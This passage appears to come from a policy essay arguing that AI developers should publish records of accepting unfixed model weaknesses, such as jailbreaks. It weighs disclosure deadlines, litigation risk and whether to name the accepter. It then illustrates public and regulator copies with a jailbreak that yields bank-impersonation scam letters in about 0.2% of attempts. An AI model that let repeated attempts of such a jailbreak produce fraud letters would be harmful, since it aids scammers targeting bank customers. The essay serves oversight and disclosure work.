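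A company that runs a model on its own servers can protect all its users from a jailbreak at once, whereas software users may take weeks to install an update. But unlike many software flaws, a jailbreak may still have no complete fix after 90 days, and once published it may also work on other companies' models. A fixed deadline for publishing jailbreaks would therefore be risky. Publishing the decision to leave a jailbreak unfixed is much safer, since an attacker learns little from reading that the head of product safety accepted the risk because retraining would have taken four months.

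The Code already includes a deadline of this kind. Companies that sign it agree not to delay or block the publication of independent evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except where a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. An outsider could then describe a model's weakness about six weeks after reporting it, even if the company had not explained why it accepted that weakness.

Company lawyers worry instead that if a model harms somebody, a signed statement that the company knew about the flaw and released the model anyway would help the victim's case. In *Grimshaw v Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto fire, partly because managers had known about cheap ways to make the fuel system safer and had put them off. A company might respond to this risk by recording less, which would leave both its executives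 and the public worse informed.

This is a serious drawback, but secrecy provides only limited protection against it. In an American lawsuit, the victim's lawyers can usually demand internal documents, including the ones in which engineers warned about the flaw. A careful acceptance record could then help the company by showing that it had considered the repair and had a good reason to wait. Lawmakers could reduce the worry further by establishing that publishing an acceptance record is not an admission of wrongdoing, as companies that sign the Code already recognise for reports of serious incidents. The law should not protect the decision itself, because a company that left out a cheap and obvious filter should have to defend that choice.

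Developers should publish the job title of the person who accepted the risk, but not the name. Publishing names could expose employees to threats, or make a middle manager the scapegoat for a decision that the whole company wanted. People might also refuse to sign, or send every small flaw to the chief executive for approval. Publishing only the title avoids most of these problems. From a title such as "head of product safety", readers can see how senior the person was and whether they also ran the product, which is what readers most need to know. The title will sometimes identify the person anyway, but it is reasonable to expect someone senior enough to accept a serious risk on the public's behalf to answer for it. The regulator's copy should include the name, because people change jobs and an investigator has to know whom to question.

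The remaining objection is that keeping records would delay releases, including those of models that are safer than the ones they replace. A system card may describe dozens of regressions, and writing a full record for each would take time. The objection holds for small flaws, but a company could cover those in a single entry that gives the job title of the person who accepted them, and keep separate records for weaknesses that could cause serious harm. It could also publish shortly after the release, as long as someone had signed off beforehand. The AI Office's 15 extra business days follow the same principle.

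For the jailbreak that produces a usable scam letter in 0.2% of attempts, the two versions might look like this:

| Field | Regulator's copy | Public copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The full text of the jailbreak | A known jailbreak can produce letters that pose as a bank |
| Evidence | Every test and its result | It worked in about 0.2% of 5,000 attempts |
| Remaining risk | Estimated losses, with the calculation | The estimated range of losses |
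| Measures in place | How the filters work and what they miss | Two filters check the model's letters |
| Accepter | Name and job | Head of product safety |
| Reason | The full reason, with costs | Retraining would take four months, and the filters stop most letters |
| Conditions and expiry | The exact success rate that reopens the decision | Lapses after 90 days, or sooner if the jailbreak becomes more reliable |

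Even the public copy could help a fraudster, who could infer from the 0.2% that repeated attempts eventually work. For a jailbreak that helped with biological weapons, the company should leave out the rate and perhaps the type of weapon, and say that it has done so. California already requires developers to describe and justify the redactions in their published safety documents, as far as they safely can, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

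Public reasons can also become promotional, because a company's communications staff would be tempted to make them sound better before publication. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic expressed more confidence about the pace of its research than it did in the private version. Someone with access to both versions has to compare them. The AI Office could do this for models sold in Europe, and the auditors the six companies have promised to hire could do it elsewhere, if their contracts allow them to publish any discrepancies.
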